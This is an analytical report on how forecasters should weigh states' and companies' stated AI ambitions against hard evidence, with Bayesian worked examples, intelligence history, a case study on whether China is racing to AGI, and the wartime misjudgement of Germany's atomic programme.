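# Stated ambitions and hard evidence in forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

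## The question and the steps of the inference

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are judgements, usually given as probabilities, about whether a state, a company or an armed group has an AI system that could do serious harm, or will have one by some date. Often no outsider, including the forecaster, has seen the system, but the forecaster knows of a stated goal. For example, a president has promised that the country will lead the world in AI by a certain year, or a company's charter commits it to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ). The forecaster must then rely largely on that goal to estimate how likely it is that the system exists.

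Intelligence services faced this problem long before AI. In *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, Bick and Potter (2026) ask how much weight analysts should give a leader's rhetoric relative to material capabilities, past behaviour, institutional constraints and leaders' strong incentives to bluff. They think that analysts who discounted such rhetoric often had good reason to, and that the consequences of discounting it have since become more serious.

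### Terms

A *stated ambition* is a goal that an actor has announced in a speech, plan, charter or roadmap. An *assumed ambition* is a goal that an assessor attributes to an actor without any statement from it. An assessor can examine the words of a stated ambition, even if they turn out to be lies, but has only a theory of the actor to support an assumed one. Around 1950, American and British agencies agreed about what the Soviet Union could do but disagreed about what it intended to do. According to Matthew Perl's comparison, reported in *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011), the Americans assumed Soviet intentions from their reading of Communist ideology, while the British drew on several factors, above all Soviet actions.

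An *intention* is narrower than an ambition. It is what the actor has resolved to do and will pay for. A *programme* consists of people, money and equipment organised to reach a goal. A *capability* is what an actor or an AI system can do now, whether or not anyone has shown it. *Hard evidence* means observations that are difficult to fake or explain otherwise, such as test results, chip deliveries or satellite images. President Lyndon Johnson gave an example in 1967, when he said that satellite photographs had shown him how many missiles the enemy had. He said that earlier American guesses had been "way off" and that the country had been building things it did not need. In 2012, Lin's *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* used the remark to show what happens when analysts assume the worst where they lack information.

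Three AI capabilities count as dangerous in this report. The first is help with biological or chemical weapons, meaning guidance that gets a person further towards making or spreading an agent than books and search engines would. The second is cyberattack, in which the system finds weaknesses in other people's software and uses them to break in, with little human direction. The third is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the engineers who build AI. Its danger is mostly indirect, because an actor that has it could develop the other two sooner than outsiders expect, and measurements of that actor's capabilities would quickly become out of date.

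In *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a secret essay of the 1950s, Kehm insisted that a capability exists only relative to stated circumstances, and gave the example that what the Soviet Union could do in Thailand depended on who would come to Thailand's aid. Similarly, a system that can break into a neglected office network may fail against a well-defended bank, so a usable forecast has to specify the task and the conditions.

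Software is harder to assess unseen than a physical weapon. An analyst can put approximate limits on an unseen tank, because no tank can cross rough ground at a hundred miles an hour. Lin argues that a cyber-weapon has no such limits, so the analyst has to inspect the code directly. The Sapphire worm of 2003 reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, even though a faulty random number generator slowed it down, and nobody could have known about that flaw without reading the code. Lin was not writing about AI models, but a trained model is also software. He also argues that counting weapons is pointless because software can be copied at no cost. This applies less well to AI, because running many copies of a large model takes *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, which depends on chips that somebody has to make and deliver.

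### From goal to decision

Between the announcement and any response to it lie six steps.

1. **Goal.** The actor has announced it or the assessor has supposed it. Mistakes begin even here, since "leading the world in AI" is a much vaguer aim than building an autonomous cyber-weapon.
2. **Intention.** The actor means it. A *costly signal*, an act that an actor without the intention would be unlikely to pay for, is worth more at this point than another speech.
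3. **Programme.** Someone has hired the people, found the money and bought the equipment.
4. **Capability.** The programme has worked.
5. **Trace.** The programme or the capability has left something that an outsider noticed. The *detection probability* is the chance that a programme, if it existed, would have left such a trace. A *false alarm* is an apparent trace of a programme that does not exist.
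6. **Decision.** A government, a company or someone else acts on the forecast, or declines to. The choice depends on the price of each possible mistake as well as on the probability.

The early steps of the inference can hold while the last one fails, as an invented case shows. The president of a mid-sized state promises that by the end of next year the army will have an AI system able to break into foreign power grids unaided. One forecaster believes her and gives 80 per cent. He is right that she is sincere, and the defence ministry hires two hundred engineers. But the engineers never get the system to work on a network they did not build themselves, and the deadline passes without the capability. A second forecaster, who dismissed the speech as electioneering, gave 5 per cent. Her forecast was more accurate, although she was wrong about both the president's intention and the programme.

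Anyone who scores only the final numbers will learn the wrong lesson from this. The first forecaster was *over-reading*, which means inferring more programme or capability from an ambition than exists. The second risked *under-reading*, which means dismissing an ambition that has a real programme or capability behind it, and she would have made that error if the ministry's engineers had been more competent.

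If either of them had split the question, they might have estimated an 80 per cent chance that the president means it, a 70 per cent chance that a president who means it gets a programme going, and a 30 per cent chance that such a programme succeeds on time. Each figure after the first is conditional on the earlier steps being true, and multiplying the three gives about 17 per cent. That covers only one route, so the forecaster also has to add the chance that the army buys or steals a system somebody else built.

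### States, companies and armed groups

States publicly describe many of their aims in speeches, budgets, white papers and doctrine. Kehm thought a government's intentions easier to estimate than a single commander's, because observable things such as past actions, economic circumstances and internal political pressures shape them. Military work is harder to see, especially when it is digital. Troops exercise in the open, but a cyber exercise on the state's own networks is, in Lin's judgement, difficult if not impossible to observe.

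Companies matter more in AI than they did in earlier arms competitions. Bick and Potter point out that nuclear weapons came out of government laboratories, which intelligence agencies could target and track, while private corporations, investors and universities now drive the breakthroughs in AI. Anyone can test a company's products, and its hiring and fund-raising are often public, but its unreleased models are harder to observe. Its announcements are also partly aimed at investors, which is a reason neither to trust nor to dismiss a stated goal. The company may exaggerate the goal to raise money, and may then really spend the money on it. Bick and Potter's example of surprise is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model released in January 2025, whose performance outsiders had not anticipated. They argue that small shifts in capital, talent or supplies can enable such an advance without showing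 up in sources that cover states.

An armed group's hostility is usually obvious, but nearly everything else about the group is hard to determine. Four British citizens attacked London's transport system with home-made bombs in 2005, and the nature of their links to al-Qaeda was still unclear when Vandepeer wrote six years later. Even a completed attack can leave the intention in doubt. The bombing of the Australian embassy in Jakarta proved that the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah could still carry out a major attack, but if the aim was to kill many embassy staff, it fell well short. An armed group that wanted dangerous AI might have no AI programme of its own to find, since it could use a model a company had built.

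The three kinds overlap. Lin cites a report of "patriotic hackers" in China who may act in the country's interests without coordinating closely with the government, and asks which of them an analyst should count as part of its forces. Bick and Potter describe a Chinese system that ties state-owned firms, venture capital and universities to party control. A company's capability may therefore be available to a state even if the state has announced nothing.

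### Prior, base rate and likelihood ratio

Any argument about such cases uses three ideas from probability. The *base rate* is how often something happened in comparable past cases. The *prior* is the probability a forecaster gives a claim before considering the evidence in question. A sensible forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts for what is distinctive about the actor. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

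Suppose that ten of a hundred comparable states have a secret programme to build an AI system for cyberattack. Before learning anything about a particular state, a forecaster should give it a 10 per cent chance of having a programme. Then its leader makes a speech about dominating cyberspace. Suppose that nine of the ten leaders with a programme make such speeches, and so do forty-five of the ninety without one, because speeches are easy to make and voters like them. Nine of the fifty-four speeches then come from states with a programme, so the probability rises from 10 to about 17 per cent. Suppose instead that the forecaster learns that the state has received a large delivery of AI chips. If eight of the ten states with a programme receive such deliveries, and only two of the other ninety do, for weather forecasting, the probability rises from 10 to 80 per cent.

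The speech moved the estimate very little, however menacing it sounded, because leaders without a programme make such speeches nearly as readily as leaders with one. The same comparison applies when no evidence turns up. If the forecaster took the base rate from states whose leaders had made such speeches, the prior already accounts for the speech, and updating on it again would count it twice.

### Capability multiplied by intent

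The best-known way of combining intention and capability is much cruder than this. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer wrote that threat-perception equals estimated capability times estimated intent. Vandepeer finds the same two terms in American and British assessments of the Soviet Union from the late 1940s, and in the 2007 American estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. Analysts seldom multiplied the two terms, but used them to frame their assessments. Segell, one of the few critics Vandepeer could find, attributed the approach's survival to its successes and to the ease of teaching it to new staff.

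Richard Betts restated the idea in 1998 as capabilities multiplied by intentions, and added that "if either one is zero, the threat is zero". This is a stronger claim than Singer's, because Singer multiplied estimates to get a perceived threat, while Betts was referring to actual capabilities and intentions. It is close to a truism that an enemy with no means can do no harm, but an *estimated* capability of zero may mean only that nobody has been able to observe what the enemy has.

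A lack of intent does not guarantee safety either. In 1962 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee warned that a nuclear missile might go off through a mechanical fault or a misunderstanding, without any government intending it. Similarly, a company trying only to build a better programming assistant could produce a system that is good at cyberattacks, and a thief or a customer could then deliberately use it to attack someone.

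Multiplying the chance of intent by the chance of capability can also rank threats wrongly, because it ignores any correlation between the two. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, found this fault, among others, in a related product that the US Department of Homeland Security used to rank terrorist risks. Suppose a forecaster gives state X a 50 per cent chance of intending to acquire a cyberattack system and a 20 per cent chance of having one, and gives state Y 40 per cent for each. The products are 10 per cent for X and 16 per cent for Y, so Y looks worse. But if X would have such a system only if it had set out to get one, its chance of having both the intention and the capability is 20 per cent. If the two are unrelated in Y, its chance remains 16 per cent, and X should rank higher. The chain of steps avoids this error because it uses the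 chance of a capability *given* a programme.

It does not avoid another problem, which arises because the other side thinks. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, and plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. A defender who knows these figures concludes that the attacker will pick B, and puts everything into defending against it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40 per cent chance that he learns it would fail and turns to A. In their example, defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. The defender's probabilities were well calibrated, but they rested on less information than the attacker would have when he acted.

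When Brown and Cox criticized Ezell's method, Ezell objected that toy examples do not prove that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right, but a counterexample does not show how often the product is misleading in practice.

After the First World War, the US Army tried to avoid this problem by teaching its intelligence officers to estimate what an enemy could do rather than what he meant to do. One instructor supported the doctrine with the example of a German commander who had changed his mind four times in a day. Kehm defended the doctrine against its critics but still concluded that estimates should consider both capabilities and intentions, provided that officers apply "the most rigid tests" to evidence about intentions.

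But the doctrine suits cases where the enemy's forces can be counted. Kehm could assume that a military leader usually knows how many missile squadrons and troops his opponent has, and Lin could assume that judgements of intent are generally less reliable than judgements of capability, especially where a capability takes years to build. In AI, the ambition has often been published but no outsider has seen the capability. A forecaster who sets intention aside in such a case has very little evidence left, so Kehm's rigid tests have to begin with the announcement.

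## What a stated goal reveals about intention

An announcement is evidence of an intention only to the extent that an actor without that intention would be less likely to make it. Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. To see why they distrust such statements, suppose state A is deciding how much disputed land to seize from state B, and B can first announce what it would fight for. If A seized less whenever B sounded determined, B would sound determined whether or not it was. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement. A company raising money from investors has the same incentive to sound determined.

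An actor can escape the problem by giving something up, or risking a loss, to back the statement. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for a leader to do this. A leader *ties hands* by making a threat or commitment that domestic audiences will punish him for abandoning, and *sinks costs* by taking an expensive step at once, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, no leader bluffs by sending either signal and then giving way when challenged. Leaders also do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon pointed out a puzzle, since the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not operate in every real case.

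In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied these ideas to AI and discussed two more kinds of cost. *Installment costs* come later, as when a government agrees to keep accounting for the use of AI chips in its data centres. *Reducible costs* come at the start, but the actor can recover them over time. Most of CSET's examples are promises of restraint or openness, but the categories also apply to ambitions. A company that buys a hundred thousand AI chips can rent them out if it loses interest in AGI, so the purchase is a weaker sign of intention than its price suggests.

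A cloud provider with no interest in AGI may buy the same chips as a laboratory whose only goal is AGI. The purchase is therefore good evidence that the buyer is serious about AI, but poor evidence of what it plans to use AI for.

However, a state's words can sometimes reveal its intentions. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can fight, back down, look for new allies, build arms or strike first. In that model, even a diplomatic statement that requires no sacrifice to make can change what others believe about a state's intentions. A plausible reason is that sounding hostile has consequences that a state with no hostile plans would rather avoid. If a Chinese leader openly declared a race to AGI, he would risk tighter American controls on chip exports, so the declaration would be stronger evidence of intention than a promise to modernise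 industry.

### The ratio in numbers

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company intends to automate AI research, which is odds of one to four. Suppose 90 per cent of companies with that intention announce it, and 60 per cent of companies without it announce it anyway because investors like to hear it. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 60, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, so the probability rises from 20 to 27 per cent.

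If the company makes no announcement, the ratio is 10 to 40, or a quarter. The odds fall to one to sixteen, a probability of about 6 per cent. Silence is stronger evidence than an announcement here, because nearly every company with the intention announces it.

Suppose the company makes the announcement and also shuts down a profitable product to free its chips for the project. If 30 per cent of companies with the intention would shut down such a product, and only 3 per cent of the others, the ratio for the shutdown is ten. The odds rise from 1.5 to 4 to 15 to 4, a probability of 79 per cent. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among companies with the same intention, those that make the announcement are no more likely than the rest to shut the product down. If managers planned both for the same investor presentation, the shutdown should raise the odds by less than a factor of ten.

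The figures also depend on which companies have reasons to keep quiet. Suppose fear of regulators deters a third of the companies that would otherwise have announced a real intention. Then 60 per cent of companies with the intention announce it, the same share as among companies without it. The ratio is one, so the forecaster learns nothing from either an announcement or silence.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

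A company's most obvious reason to exaggerate is money. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted an equivalent of AGI within 12 to 24 months, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "a near-term thing". Johanna Costigan observes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on Chinese technology policy, that markets react to such remarks and that the heads of the laboratories stand to gain whether they meet their targets or miss them. The predictions may well be sincere, but a chief executive who privately expected AGI in 2040 would also have some reason to make them.

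Officials have budgets and targets to think about. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer describes Chinese local governments racing to build data centres to meet regional goals, often without regard to demand. States may also exaggerate their strength or willingness to fight to deter a challenger or win a concession. They can safely boast about an AI system because observers can't count such systems the way they count military equipment in a parade.

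Understatement also has advantages. A state may hide a capability so that opponents cannot counter it, or play down a plan to avoid looking like the aggressor. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that in early 2025 China's vice-premier Ding Xuexiang said the country would not engage in "unrestrained international competition" over AI. He may have been describing policy or trying to calm Washington. A company may keep quiet about an unreleased model to prevent competitors from copying its approach and to avoid questions from regulators.

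The same actor can exaggerate to one audience and understate to another. If a company promises its investors AGI in two years and assures legislators that its models are ordinary software, a forecaster can learn little from either statement. A statement is better evidence if the speaker had a motive to say the opposite, as when a company warns investors that its main project may fail.

### Which signals assessors notice

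A signal that theorists consider credible may still not persuade the people who receive it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines which signals governments actually used to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials. The cases are Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the views of the Soviet Union held by the Carter administration from 1977 to 1980 and the second Reagan administration from 1985 to 1988.

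She compared three accounts. According to the *behaviour thesis*, observers respond to actions other than arming that involve sacrifice or risk, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty. According to the *capabilities thesis*, they respond to the size of the adversary's forces and to changes in it. Her own account, the *selective attention thesis*, predicts that different observers will use different evidence. Leaders will notice whatever fits their existing beliefs or has made a vivid impression on them, above all in personal meetings. Intelligence agencies will use whatever they are expert at measuring, which is usually weapons.

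Carter's advisers drew different conclusions from the same Soviet actions. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant and did not mention military capabilities. Brzezinski came to see the Soviet intervention in Ethiopia as part of a larger design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were taking opportunities as they arose, and still thought so after they invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. But the invasion changed Carter's mind. Yarhi-Milo attributes this partly to a sense of personal betrayal, because Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that June and believed they had reached an understanding. In their joint estimates, the American intelligence agencies inferred Soviet intentions mainly from Soviet strategic power, and agencies that thought the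 Soviets were weaker also thought they were less aggressive.

The division was even sharper under Reagan, who met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and repeatedly cited his impressions from them as a reason to believe that Gorbachev wanted better relations. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence for most of the term, never changed his view of Soviet aims, despite a treaty that removed Soviet missiles on American terms and the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. The intelligence agencies kept treating Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical through 1987 and 1988. They were still warning five days after the Berlin Wall fell that the Warsaw Pact might attack Western Europe without provocation.

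Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away with the impression that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had been urging ministers since 1934 to take seriously what Hitler had written and what German officials and broadcasters were saying. The Chiefs of Staff counted German forces and estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

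Chamberlain and Vansittart both relied on statements that did not bind Hitler. But Hitler made his promises to Chamberlain in private and badly needed to reassure him, while much of what Vansittart read had been written for Germans. An assessor in 1938 could have asked which audience Hitler had more reason to deceive, though the answer is easier to see with hindsight.

Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention in all three cases and moderate support for the behaviour thesis among leaders. She found the capabilities thesis useful mainly for explaining what intelligence agencies did, though the British evidence for this is weaker because the Foreign Office, not the military, handled political intelligence. All her cases are of democracies judging dictatorships. She also did not ask whether the assessments were right, so her results show which evidence people used, which may not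 be the evidence they should have used.

People also give more weight to the hostile signals they notice than to equally strong benign ones, according to *Quick on the Draw*, a study of how individuals judge states whose intentions are unclear.

Yarhi-Milo also noticed a circular argument in the intelligence estimates. Analysts assumed something about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. A forecaster would make the same mistake by assuming that China wants AGI, projecting its chip purchases on that assumption, and then citing the projection as evidence that China wants AGI.

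### Whether China is racing to AGI

American politicians and AI companies often describe a race with China to AGI, and some people have called for an American "Manhattan Project" to win it. China's official plans are public, but competent readers disagree about what they reveal about its intentions.

Part of the disagreement over whether China takes AGI seriously is about what the question means. ChinaTalk's 2025 piece, an invented debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, counts people as taking AGI seriously only if they expect it within years rather than decades and think this justifies very large investments. The strongest argument that China does take it seriously, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), is chiefly about whether the Communist Party has made AGI a goal of national planning, which it could do without racing to build it.

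The documentary evidence begins in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its research topics included models and theory for "general artificial intelligence". In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore the uncharted frontiers of AI. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new institute, BIGAI, to build general agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo, the party's leadership body, stressed developing what most English accounts call AGI. Shanghai announced a programme under the same name in April 2025. That August the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

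The Jamestown Foundation reads all this as one policy in which frontier research and industrial adoption support each other. Adoption brings growth and legitimacy, and research brings control over the underlying technology. If that is right, a Chinese official who talks about factories is not necessarily indifferent to AGI. But plans for factories cannot be evidence for a race to AGI either, because a government interested only in factories would write them too.

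CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* reviews Chinese scientific papers published in Chinese and English from 2018 to 2022. Most dealt with routine applications, but the researchers also found a significant body of work on technologies that might lead to AGI, including attempts to reproduce reasoning, creativity and common sense. Many scientists took part in this work, with the greatest concentration around Beijing, and foreign contributions supported it but did not drive it. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

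Papers are better evidence than speeches because scientists spend years on them, but they are mainly evidence about the scientists. Researchers in Britain and Canada also publish on reasoning and common sense, so the papers are evidence of the Chinese state's intentions only to the extent that China produces more of them than a similar country with no national plan for AGI would. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that the 2017 goal was only a slogan.

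Some companies have stated their aims plainly. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said that "our destination is AGI". In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba sells cloud computing and has investors to please, so Wu had reasons to say this whether or not he believed it. But the company had also committed 380 billion yuan, about 52 billion dollars, to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade.

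### What the Chinese term means

The Politburo's term was 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* means "general", often in the sense of "general-purpose", so the phrase can refer to AI that matches people or to AI that does many tasks instead of one. A couple of months after the meeting, an opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and explained the phrase by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI. The writer added that the general kind was still in its early stages. ChinaTalk's Skeptic gives the article a good deal of weight because state media commonly clarify major policy announcements in this way. The Believer replies that everyone was discussing human-level AI in the spring of 2023, and the Politburo can hardly have missed it.

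Other Chinese organisations use the phrase in both senses. BIGAI has it in its Chinese name and clearly means something close to human cognition. The organisers of a 2023 competition in Anhui province used it for "innovation applications", and offered the winners financing and, in some cases, provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars, so a team with a good traffic-control program had an obvious reason to call it general AI. The Politburo could easily have used the phrase in either sense, so the likelihood ratio for its choice of words is close to one. The newspaper's explanation somewhat favours the modest reading.

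The translation problem also weakens part of the Jamestown Foundation's case. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its departments to coordinate 通用大模型, which means "general large models" and naturally describes systems like the one behind ChatGPT. Jamestown took this as a sign that AGI had entered the "operating system" of industrial strategy. It also argues that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions, although he did not use the term. Jamestown says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not go as far as using 通用人工智能, but those characters appear in the passage it quotes from the 2017 plan. Its case therefore relies partly on an ambition that Chinese officials have stated in ambiguous words and partly on one that Jamestown has assumed.

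### Money, chips and organisation

The main evidence against a race is what the state has funded. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the government's AI "megaproject" was about 300 million dollars, split among dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo meeting, the industry ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round, but listed it alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects it described were to have data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

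In January 2025 the Bank of China launched a five-year scheme worth a trillion yuan, or about 28 billion dollars a year, to fund AI, robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. The backers of Stargate, an American data-centre venture, intended to spend 100 billion dollars a year on computing for AGI.

Such budget comparisons reveal less about intention than they seem to, because a government could want AGI badly and still have less to spend on it than American companies do, especially while export controls limit the chips it can buy. The Believer makes this objection, and the Skeptic answers with better evidence. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they went to small, scattered data centres, many of which stood partly idle. A government set on reaching AGI soon would have had a strong reason to bring them together.

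That argument assumes that AGI will be built on very large computing clusters. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines Chinese scientists' doubts about large language models, which need such clusters. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a different approach, in which AI deployed across a city learns from real-world data and so becomes more general. William Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that 30 to 40 per cent of the Chinese government's spending on AGI may go to alternative approaches.

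If so, the lack of giant clusters counts for less. But Hannas estimated the share by counting funding items in government documents, and he says nobody knows the exact sums, so it may be a large share of a small total. Wuhan is also an ambiguous example, because the city is using AI to improve production, commerce and the supervision of its residents, which it would also do if adoption were the only aim.

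Two other arguments in the debate are weaker than they appear. Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, both met Liang Wenfeng within weeks of DeepSeek's success. Vivid events like these meetings impressed the leaders in Yarhi-Milo's cases, but Xi and Li meet many technology executives every year, and hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the most prestigious seats at Xi's meeting. The Skeptic cites the months the search company Baidu had to wait in 2023 for a licence to release its chatbot. But a rule about public release need not slow the training of models inside a laboratory, so a government could enforce it and still be racing.

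ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, particularly about government policy. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, also from 2025, agrees, arguing that China's strategy puts long-term development first.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The government's next major statement was the 15th Five-Year Plan, in early 2026, which covers the years to 2030. Martin Chorzempa, a contributor to DigiChina's collection, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The ambiguous phrase appears again. Costigan translates the passage as a call for the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" and considers this the closest the planners came to AGI. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, also translates the verb as "explore", but has the plan exploring the development of artificial general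 intelligence.

Costigan also points out that the government left AGI out of its annual work report for 2026, and infers that it regards AGI as a longer-term goal. The omission is modest evidence against a race, since a government in a hurry would probably want its officials to work on AGI this year. Chorzempa finds military metaphors in the five-year plan, including a call to "storm heavily fortified positions", along with talk of fierce international competition, so Beijing probably wasn't playing down its aims to avoid alarming Washington.

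The passages on computing give mixed evidence of an intention to race to AGI. According to Schaefer, the planners want to pool the country's computing power, send work to underused data centres and stop local officials from building unnecessary ones. This would help thousands of firms that each need a little computing more than it would help one enormous training run, which normally needs its chips close together. But Triolo notes that the planners also want to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters, which a race to AGI with large models would need.

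Public evidence up to early 2026 suggests that several Chinese companies intend to build AGI, and that the state supports research towards some form of general AI as a distant goal but focuses mainly on industrial adoption. There is little sign of a state-led race, although most of these documents would look the same if the state were concealing a project. ChinaTalk said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources and changed their tone in public. More specific observations would help to distinguish a concealed project from the absence of one.

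| What to look for | If the state is racing to AGI | If industrial adoption comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce AI chips | Officials gather them in a few very large training clusters | Officials spread them among industries and small firms |
| Organisation | One central project has its own leader, budget and deadline | Ministries and provinces award many small grants |
| Wording | Leaders refer unmistakably to human-level AI or superintelligence, in annual plans as well | Leaders keep to the ambiguous phrase, and mostly in long-range plans |
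| Targets | Planners specify what the best model must be able to do | Planners specify how many firms and agencies must use AI |

If Chinese officials took chips away from paying industrial customers and gave them to a single laboratory, that would reveal much more about the government's aims than further spending on chip factories. A government that cared mainly about AI adoption would have no reason to divert chips this way. But a government worried about export controls would want domestic chips whatever it meant to do with them, so even spending as large as the 47 billion dollar third round of China's semiconductor fund does not show whether adoption is its main aim.

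## From an assumed goal to a hidden programme

People who argue about China's intentions can cite Chinese documents, but forecasts of a secret programme often begin with much less evidence. The assessor assumes that an actor has a goal, works out what would achieve it, and concludes that the actor must be building that. For example, an assessor might assume that a government wants military supremacy, reason that AGI would deliver it, and conclude that the government must have a hidden AGI project.

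The argument depends on four premises, which the people who use it rarely state. The assessor has to be right about the actor's goal. The actor has to believe that Y is the best way to reach it, whatever the assessor believes. The actor also has to have the time, money, materials and skilled people that Y requires. Finally, nothing else can matter more to the actor, such as a war that needs the same engineers or fear of the consequences if the project were discovered.

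Doubts about the premises compound, as do doubts about the steps from goal to capability. If each of the four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent.

### Mirror imaging

*Mirror imaging* is the habit of assuming that other people reason as we do. It mostly affects the premise about means. Someone who has decided that Y is the best way to achieve X finds it hard to believe that a competent opponent has looked at the same facts and decided otherwise. An engineer in San Francisco who expects AGI to settle the balance of power may assume that the Politburo expects this too.

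The Soviet Union seems to have made this mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon renounced the American weapons in 1969 and had them destroyed. Soviet leaders assumed the United States would cheat on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and partly for that reason they cheated on it themselves by running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Assessors who are wary of mirror imaging can still go wrong by assuming that foreigners are unusually irrational or backward. American officials made both errors about atomic weapons within ten years.

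### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible, and in October 1941 Roosevelt approved the work that became the Manhattan Project. Many of the scientists who pressed for it, including several refugees from Hitler, believed they were in a race with Germany and that Germany was probably ahead.

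They had reasons for this belief. Vince Houghton's *The Nuclear Spies*, a history of American atomic intelligence discussed by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes how much American physicists admired German science. Germany had also captured important laboratories as it conquered Europe. The physicists knew that a bomb was worth a huge effort, and they assumed that German colleagues at least as good as they were would have concluded the same. According to Houghton, the thought of German superiority "drove them almost to panic".

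The panic led the scientists to lobby for an intelligence service in the summer of 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took it over in September 1943. His staff combed the scientific literature and interviewed researchers who had German contacts. They found very little, and took the lack of evidence as a sign that the Germans were good at keeping secrets. German scientists were publishing on subjects the Americans censored, but Groves's staff decided that the Nazi government allowed this in order to deceive them. British code-breakers read thousands of German messages without finding compelling evidence of a bomb project, but the Americans gave this little weight because they had no direct access to the source.

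This kind of reasoning can't show that a programme does not exist. If silence is evidence of a secret programme, then open publication is at least weak evidence against one. Groves's staff treated neither silence nor publication as evidence against a programme. Comparing the case with their own project would have helped them, since they knew that a country building a bomb had reason to stop its physicists from publishing.

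Germany had a small research effort. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Hitler's armaments chief Albert Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and German arms factories needed the materials and workers. In the spring of 1945 the work was still basic research.

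The Americans had correctly assumed that Hitler would have liked a weapon that could destroy a city, but they misjudged whether Germany had the resources to build one in time and what its government would give up to get it.

They discovered their error through the Alsos Mission, teams of soldiers and scientists who followed the invading armies across Europe. In November 1944 the teams found documents in Strasbourg that convinced them Germany would not get the bomb. Joshua Rovner, a contributor to the roundtable, suspects that British code-breakers and the American Office of Strategic Services had sensed this months earlier. He suggests that Groves's unit may have been slow because it existed only to look for a German bomb. Some doubt remained, and in December an American agent, Moe Berg, took a pistol to a lecture in Zurich by the physicist Werner Heisenberg, whom he might have assassinated.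 Berg decided that Germany had no sophisticated programme and left Heisenberg alone.

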